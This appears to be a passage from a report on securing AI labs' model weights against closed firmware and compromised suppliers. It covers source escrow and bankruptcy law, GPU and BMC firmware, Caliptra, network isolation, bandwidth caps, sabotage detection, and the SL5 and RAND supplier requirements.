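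Escrow also creates another copy for attackers to steal. An escrow agent that holds source code from hundreds of companies is an attractive target, and a vendor could reasonably insist that the agent keep deposits encrypted and offline between tests.

### Section 365(n)

Bankruptcy law can interfere with the release of source code from escrow. In the United States, a bankrupt company may "reject" contracts it no longer wants to perform. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court held that a bankrupt company could use this power to end a customer's right to use its technology. The decision alarmed companies that depended on licensed software, and in 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

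Under this section, a customer whose licence has been rejected can either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its existing rights for the rest of the term and go on paying royalties. If it keeps them, the trustee who manages the bankrupt company must not stop the customer from obtaining the licensed material from someone else, such as an escrow agent, where the contract allows this. The protection extends to any agreement "supplementary" to the licence, so lawyers usually describe the escrow contract that way.

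The section protects only rights that the customer had before the bankruptcy. A lab licensed only to run a firmware binary keeps that right, but it can get the source only if it had already negotiated a right to it. The lab also cannot force the bankrupt company to write fixes, answer questions or deposit newer code.

The event that triggers release of the source from escrow also needs careful drafting. A clause that changes a contract solely because one side has become insolvent is often unenforceable under American bankruptcy law, so a vendor's creditors might challenge a release that depends on bankruptcy alone. A safer clause releases the source when the vendor fails to provide something the customer needs, such as a security fix by an agreed deadline.

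Many companies that supply server parts are based outside the United States, where other insolvency rules apply. Qimonda, a German maker of memory chips, became insolvent in 2009, and its administrator tried to end the patent licences held by companies such as Samsung and Intel. A US appeals court ruled in 2013 that section 365(n) protected those licences, but only for the American patents. A lab that buys from a Taiwanese or German supplier also needs advice on that country's insolvency law.

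### A lab receives the GPU firmware

Suppose a lab owns 20,000 GPUs that the maker no longer supports. Researchers publish a flaw in the firmware. When the driver sends a certain command, the GPU's control processor copies the data without checking its length. An attacker who controls the host can use the flaw to run code on the GPU. The maker declines to fix it, the escrow agent finds that a release event has occurred, and the lab receives the source.

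The lab's engineers find the faulty function within an hour. The fix is one line that rejects any command that is too long. They need four more things to get that line running on the GPUs.

Firmware may compile only with an old version of a particular compiler, perhaps one the maker altered for its own processor or licensed from another company. A newer compiler might produce an image that is too large for the device's memory or behaves differently. If the escrow deposit doesn't include the tools and permission to use them, the lab could spend months finding substitutes.

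**Hardware documentation.** The source will contain instructions such as "write 3 to register 0x8A40, then wait". Without the chip's manuals, the engineers can't tell whether the wait is a safety measure or a leftover from an early prototype. They can make their one-line repair without knowing this, but a deeper change could make the GPUs unreliable or damage them.

The engineers who wrote the code know why it works as it does and which tests catch mistakes. The lab could hire some of them if the escrow contract stops the maker from enforcing confidentiality agreements against them. Otherwise the lab's own staff will have to learn a large and unfamiliar program while the flaw remains unfixed.

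The GPU accepts only firmware signed with the maker's key, so it will reject the lab's repaired image even if the repair is correct.

Without the key, the rest is almost useless for repairing the GPUs. The source can still help the lab's engineers look for similar flaws, find out exactly which commands are dangerous, and decide whether to retire the GPUs or move them to work that doesn't involve valuable weights. If they can also rebuild the maker's last release, they can check that the GPUs are running what the source describes.

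Putting the signing key in escrow would be a poor solution because the same key probably protects every customer's GPUs, and anyone who stole it from the escrow agent could attack all of them. It would be better for the maker to deposit a signed file that makes only the lab's GPUs, listed by serial number, accept firmware signed by the lab. A thief could not use a stolen copy against anyone else's machines, or against the lab's without the lab's private key. The GPUs must support such a file when they leave the factory, so the lab has to raise this with the maker before ordering the hardware.

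Escrow is more promising for BMC firmware than for GPU firmware. BMC firmware is smaller, its makers depend more on individual customers, and a server maker can agree to install the lab's key during manufacture. If a lab can get a usable escrow contract for only one closed part of its servers, it should probably choose the BMC.

### Review and escrow against the six failures

The entries for review assume that the lab, or someone it trusts, has read the source for the release the lab runs. "Rebuild" means compiling that source on independent computers and comparing the result with the shipped binary.

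| Failure | Source review | Source escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the image after release | Missed by reading; caught if the lab compares its copy with a rebuild | Caught if the lab compares its copy with the agent's test build |
| The release is outdated and flawed | Reviewers may find the flaw, but the vendor has to fix it | No help while the vendor still supports the product |
| An attacker steals the signing key | Missed by reading; a rebuild exposes the malicious image | Caught if the lab compares its copy with the agent's test build |
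| An attacker compromises the build system | Missed by reading; usually caught by a rebuild | Usually caught if the agent builds and compares that release |
| The vendor's source has a flaw or backdoor | Many honest mistakes caught, and some backdoors | Missed until the agent releases the source and the lab reads it |
| The vendor stops supplying fixes | No help | The lab can write a repair, but can install it only if the device accepts the lab's signature |

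## Can a lab replace closed code or limit what it can do?

A lab that gets a vendor's source code out of escrow may still be unable to install a repair, because the device accepts only code signed by the vendor. The lab can also reduce its dependence on the vendor by replacing a closed component with code it can read and compile, or by keeping the component and restricting what that component can access and send.

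### Open firmware for the BMC

OpenBMC is open-source BMC firmware based on Linux. Companies including Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Intel have helped write it. A lab that runs it can audit and rebuild the code.

Most of the work is adapting OpenBMC to a particular circuit board. The firmware must specify which wire carries which temperature reading, how fast the fans must spin, and in what order to switch on each part. The server maker has this information, and a wrong guess could overheat a machine full of GPUs. A lab should look for a maker that already ships OpenBMC and ask for the complete source of the shipped image, since makers often add closed programs of their own. There seem to be no published figures for the cost of this adaptation.

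Some closed code remains even then. The management chip (BMC), which often comes from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, starts by running code that is fixed in the chip. It also still installs closed firmware on the GPUs and other parts.

Open code can have serious flaws too. CVE-2021-39296 let an attacker bypass OpenBMC's login with crafted messages and take full control of the server, much as the later flaw in AMI's firmware did. A lab that builds its own OpenBMC image can install a fix for a flaw like this without waiting for a server maker. Attackers also join open projects. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils that a contributor had planted after spending about two years gaining the maintainers' trust.

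### Writing GPU routines

A lab can avoid cuBLAS and cuDNN by writing its own GPU routines. It can write them with NVIDIA's open CUTLASS templates or in Triton, an open-source, Python-like language from OpenAI.

In 2022, the programmer Simon Boehm publicly documented writing one such routine, for multiplying matrices on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. His simplest version ran at 1.3 percent of cuBLAS's speed. He needed two weekends to reach about 80 percent and four more weekends to reach 94 percent. His routine handled one operation at one numerical precision on one GPU, while cuBLAS covers many of each.

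In 2024, engineers at IBM and Meta ran two models of about 8 billion parameters using only Triton routines. On an H100, the models produced text at 76 to 78 percent of their usual speed. A lab with the same slowdown would need about 30 percent more GPUs for the same output. A leading lab could probably do better. In 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own matrix routines and reported that they matched or beat expert-tuned libraries across a range of matrix sizes.

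These routines still pass through ptxas, NVIDIA's closed compiler, and need the CUDA driver and the GSP firmware. DeepSeek's work suggests how a lab might check the compiler's output. Its engineers compared routines from two compiler versions and noticed that the newer one flipped a single bit in some instructions. They worked out that the bit affected scheduling, then made the same change in their own compiled routines. A lab that relies on a few hundred short routines could examine each one this way, but it could not examine all of cuBLAS. On AMD's GPUs, Triton can use AMD's open compiler instead of a closed one.

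A lab that writes its own routines can also verify much more easily that they cannot leak data. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host could combine individually harmless GPU operations into a sequence that leaks data. They suggest verifying that fused routines, which perform several steps at once, cannot leak data alone or in combination, and then allowing only those routines.

### Nova and NVK

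Nova is a new open kernel driver for NVIDIA GPUs that its developers began adding to Linux in 2025. NVK is an open user-mode driver for Vulkan, a standard that programs use for graphics and general computing. Its own compiler generates NVIDIA machine instructions without ptxas.

Together, Nova and the open Vulkan driver could give a lab open-source code all the way from its program to the GPU. Nova still depends on NVIDIA's signed GSP firmware, though, so closed code would keep running on the GPU that holds the weights. The lab would also have to rewrite its CUDA programs for Vulkan, and neither driver was designed for training on thousands of GPUs.

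Nova adds less than it seems to, because NVIDIA's own kernel modules are already open. It helps an auditor mainly because its developers discuss each change in public, whereas NVIDIA publishes snapshots. For now, a lab will probably get more from reading these projects' code and notes than from running them. NVK's compiler is also evidence that outsiders can replace ptxas.

### A lab's own chips

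A lab that designs its own accelerator can write the firmware and hold the signing keys. Reuters reported in February 2025 that OpenAI had a team of 40 people designing a chip with Broadcom. Industry sources in the report estimated that one version of an ambitious chip could cost $500 million, and that software and supporting parts could double that.

A lab that designs its own chip still depends on closed parts. Chip designers commonly license the circuits for memory and high-speed links from other companies, and some of these circuits have their own firmware. Designers also use closed design tools and rely on an outside factory. The server's main processors, network cards and baseboard management controller (BMC) need separate replacements.

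If a lab designs its own chip, a spy on its firmware team could plant a backdoor, and fewer outsiders would have a chance to find it than one in a GPU that thousands of companies use. Designing a chip makes sense for a lab that also wants cheaper computing, but security alone would rarely justify the cost.

### Caliptra

A new chip also needs a root of trust. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established Caliptra in 2022 so that chipmakers could share an open one. Caliptra is a circuit that a chipmaker builds into a processor, GPU or drive controller. It occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre and creates the chip's cryptographic identity in less than 200 milliseconds, according to CHIPS Alliance (2024), the open-hardware group that hosts the project.

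Anyone can read and reuse Caliptra's firmware and its circuit design, which engineers write as code. The project does not cover the chipmaker's physical layout, defences against physical interference or final testing, nor the security of the factory that gives each chip its secret. So a lab can audit the design, but it has no simple way to confirm that the chip in its server matches, because it cannot rebuild a chip and compare hashes.

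Early review matters for a root of trust because nobody can patch its first code once it is in silicon. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), Microsoft commissioned the firm's review of Caliptra, a root of trust, when it was at version 0.9. The reviewers' checks included whether an attacker could silently drop a measurement from the record.

Caliptra supports what CHIPS Alliance calls "dual signature verification of equal imposition". In outline, it works like this:

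1. The manufacturer signs a firmware release.
2. The owner decides whether to accept the release, and adds its own signature.
3. When the chip starts, it checks both signatures and runs the firmware only if both are valid.

If a chip requires signatures from both the manufacturer and the lab, a thief who steals the manufacturer's key cannot install firmware with that key alone. The lab also cannot install its own repairs unless the manufacturer signs them. Old releases that the lab once approved still have both signatures, so the chip still needs rollback protection.

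The double check may not cover all the firmware on the chip. In the simpler "passive" design, another controller loads the main firmware and Caliptra only records measurements of it. Version 2 adds a fuller design, in which Caliptra loads the firmware of the controller that manages the rest of the chip. To know what the check covers, a buyer would have to ask which design a product uses and which images require the owner's signature.

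Caliptra would also leave most of a GPU's firmware closed. Its open code can identify an NVIDIA firmware image and help control which image runs, but it cannot show what the image does.

The public evidence that products contain Caliptra is mostly promises. CHIPS Alliance lists it as a commitment for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips. The 2.1 hardware design was announced on 15 October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), and chips usually take years to get from a design to a data centre. CHIPS Alliance also lists speakers from Intel, Marvell and NVIDIA for talks related to the project at a summit in October 2026. None of this shows that a particular server on sale in late 2026 contains Caliptra, so a lab should get a written answer for each chip.

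### Restricting what devices can reach

To contain closed firmware, a lab assumes that some of it is malicious and limits what it can reach. The lab can start by putting its baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on a separate management network with no route to the internet. In 2023, CISA and NSA recommended isolating BMC connections. Each BMC should be able to reach only a few guarded management machines and not the other BMCs, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot easily spread to the rest.

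Connecting BMCs through separate cables and switches is safer than using a virtual network on shared equipment, which relies on closed switch firmware to keep the traffic apart. The lab also has to check that the BMC cannot use the server's main network port, which many boards allow. Even with complete network separation, the server and its BMC are still connected internally, and an attacker who already controlled the server could have used that connection to exploit AMI's login flaw.

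A different control restricts access to memory. Network cards and GPUs can read the host's memory without involving the main processor. An IOMMU is hardware that checks each such request against a table kept by the operating system and blocks any address not listed. Malicious firmware on a network card could then reach only the memory that the host had shared with the card.

IOMMU protection is weaker in practice. For *Thunderclap* (2019), Markettos and colleagues built a fake network card and found that it could reach sensitive data on several operating systems even with the IOMMU on, because the systems had shared more memory with the card than it needed. Developers have since fixed some of these problems.

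In AI servers, the fastest route between network cards and GPU memory can bypass the IOMMU. NVIDIA's documentation for NCCL warns that forcing this traffic through the main processor can slow it badly or even hang the program. A lab that wants fast training may therefore switch off the IOMMU's check on the network card, the device best placed to steal weights. The lab could instead use the fast route only inside the cluster and handle all outside connections with separate network cards that cannot access GPU memory.

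### Air gaps and pairs of encryptors

An air gap removes any connection to outside networks. Thiergart and colleagues want the whole SL5 network to have one, with the weights in smaller isolated areas inside it called Weight Enclaves. Malicious firmware in an enclave could read the weights but would have no outside connection to send them over.

An air gap does not stop a corrupted firmware release, because the lab still has to bring updates in. People also carry disks across the gap. Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that a nearby attacker might read, so the draft calls for shielded racks around the machines that process the most sensitive models.

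The draft requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on each link between a lab's sites. The inner device encrypts the data, and the outer device encrypts the result. An attacker who controls the outer device sees only data that the inner one has already encrypted. An attacker who controls the inner device can read the data there, but the outer device encrypts whatever the inner one sends.

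This works only if the two devices fail independently. The draft treats suppliers as different if different companies make the encryptors, but two companies can buy the same chip or use the same cryptographic library. A lab should compare the devices' components as well as their brand names.

Placing a second GPU after the first would not protect the weights in this way, because the first GPU has to read them to do any work.

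### A cap on outbound data

A model's weights are much larger than most of the things a lab needs to send out, so the lab can slow theft by limiting the total rate at which data leaves. At 1 megabit per second, sending 1 terabyte of weights (8 × 10^12 bits) takes 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days.

An attacker may not need the full terabyte, since models still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight, according to RAND. If the terabyte contains 16-bit weights, a 4-bit copy is 250 GB and takes about 23 days to transfer. RAND advises labs to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which cuts the time to about 9 days.

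For SL4, RAND gives an example limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year, counting all connections together. For a 1 TB model, this is 50 GB a year, or about 12,700 bits per second. The 1-megabit link is nearly 80 times as fast as this limit allows.

A limit this low severely restricts what the model can be used for. If each token, or fragment of a word, takes four bytes, a 1-megabit link can serve about 600 people who each receive 50 tokens per second. Under RAND's example limit, it could serve eight. This helps explain why the experts RAND interviewed argued so heatedly about rate limits. Some thought labs could adopt them without much inconvenience, while others thought they were harmful and ineffective.

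The cap is more practical for a lab that uses its model mainly for internal research, the draft's primary case. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only summaries of results. They do not specify the exact limit.

How the lab enforces the cap matters as much as the size of the cap. A network switch can restrict a port to 1 megabit per second, but the switch's firmware, which is also closed code, applies that limit. An attacker who controls the firmware can make it ignore the limit while still reporting that the limit is on.

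RAND therefore wants the hardware itself to limit how fast data can leave, for example through a low-bandwidth cable, and wants all outside connections to pass through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. A lab could build a small converter with a fixed clock, keep it outside the server, and measure the signal on the wire with its own instruments. It would also have to find every other route out, including the BMC's port, because data could bypass the limit through any connection it missed.

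Even a perfectly enforced cap on outgoing bandwidth protects only large files. At 1 megabit per second, 450 MB can leave in an hour, enough for a great deal of source code or research notes, and a 256-bit encryption key can leave in less than a thousandth of a second.

### Sabotage inside the enclave

An air gap and a bandwidth cap would not stop sabotage by malicious code, which does not have to send data out or receive instructions from outside. GPU firmware could slightly alter some calculations during training, and a BMC could switch off servers or disable them permanently. The code could start on a fixed date or when it detects a certain pattern in the training data.

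Ordinary hardware faults can make sabotage harder to recognize. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six of them to GPUs that had silently computed wrong results. An engineer who found another wrong result would have little reason to suspect an attack.

A lab can look for sabotage by repeating a random sample of calculations on another company's chips. This takes extra computing, but it lets the lab test results without trusting the firmware that produced them. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently, so the lab would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a careful attacker would try to stay within that limit. If the lab finds a problem, it can go back to a copy of the model saved earlier in training.

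### What the SL5 draft and RAND ask of suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues accept that labs will use commercial accelerators, and their draft requires these chips to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if an attacker fully controls the host. Their reason is that firmware implements the other protections, so anyone who can change it can turn them off.

Before accepting a delivery, the lab tests a sample of the accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that device attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, the lab has critical components custom-built and keeps their source code, build scripts and tests. The draft leaves each lab to decide which components to have custom-built.

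Sampling is better at finding a widespread defect than a targeted attack. Suppose someone has tampered with 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000. A sample of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of them. The lab would have to test about 2,600 for a 95 percent chance, and it would still need tests that can detect the change.

Most of these rules don't help if an attacker compromises the manufacturer. The chips accept the malicious firmware because it is signed, and the sampled chips pass because their memory protection and attestation work normally unless someone triggers the backdoor, which nobody does during the tests. The signature rule also prevents the lab from replacing the malicious firmware.

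The draft tries to make such a compromise less likely by asking for screening of suppliers' developers and protection against tampering throughout design and manufacture. If those measures fail, the bandwidth cap still slows the theft of weights, but the draft offers much less protection against sabotage. A later version of the standard should require a second signature, from the lab. This would fit the existing rule, because the chip would still reject anything the manufacturer had not signed.

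RAND's 2024 recommendations are stricter about who may supply a lab:

| Subject | RAND | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Software | At SL5, the lab builds it all or gets it from an extremely reliable source | The lab has critical components custom-built where the risk is unacceptable |
| Hardware suppliers | At SL5, the lab itself, or companies that well-informed and reliable sources continuously vet and recommend | An inventory of suppliers, continuous assessment, and several sources where feasible |
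| Checks on hardware | Source-code audits from SL4; formal verification of key parts at SL5 | Tests on a sample of accelerators, and physical inspection |
| Outbound data | At SL4, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size a year; at SL5, no more than 50 GB a month from an isolated network | A hardware cap that the lab sets according to the model's size and the threat |

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. An audit of the source could find a backdoor that the draft's acceptance tests would miss, so RAND's approach protects better against a compromised manufacturer. But RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The task force behind the draft wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which leaves little time to replace every closed part.

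RAND suggests that the national-security community could give labs a short list of trusted hardware companies. Labs would benefit from intelligence they cannot gather themselves, but they would have to trust agencies that sometimes want weaknesses in commercial products. The NSA, for example, designed the Dual EC random-number generator that Juniper used. A lab should therefore treat such a list as useful evidence and still do its own checks.

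### Can labs demand more from chip vendors?

Large buyers have changed chipmakers' behaviour before. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, which drew on conversations with engineers at the project's launch, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require a root of trust based on Caliptra in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. NVIDIA now has a seat on the committee that governs the project. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the committee decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so no single company can dictate the design.

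Labs can also ask a vendor for the same feature together, so the vendor can spread the cost across all of them. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, and chip providers took part in the task force. Google's and Amazon's chips also give some labs a credible alternative to NVIDIA.

Labs may struggle to negotiate over closed code, because a vendor with more orders than it can fill has little reason to accept difficult terms. The vendor also has trade secrets in its firmware to protect, and a lab with years of CUDA code cannot quickly switch to another vendor. Many labs rent their GPUs, so the cloud operator is the vendor's customer and negotiates the contract. NVIDIA has also invested in several AI labs, which may give it influence over companies that ought to be pressing it for better terms.

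Timing further weakens the labs' position. Thiergart and colleagues stress that hardware security features take years to develop and that designers have to include them before finalising a chip for production. A lab that asks for changes when it places an order can change the contract, the documents and perhaps the firmware, but not the circuit.

A single lab probably can't make NVIDIA hand over its GPU source code. It has a better chance with requests that are easy for the vendor to grant and reveal no secrets, such as support for a second signature, or permission for an outside reviewer to rebuild each release. Labs should make these requests jointly with the cloud operators, and start with chips that are still being designed.
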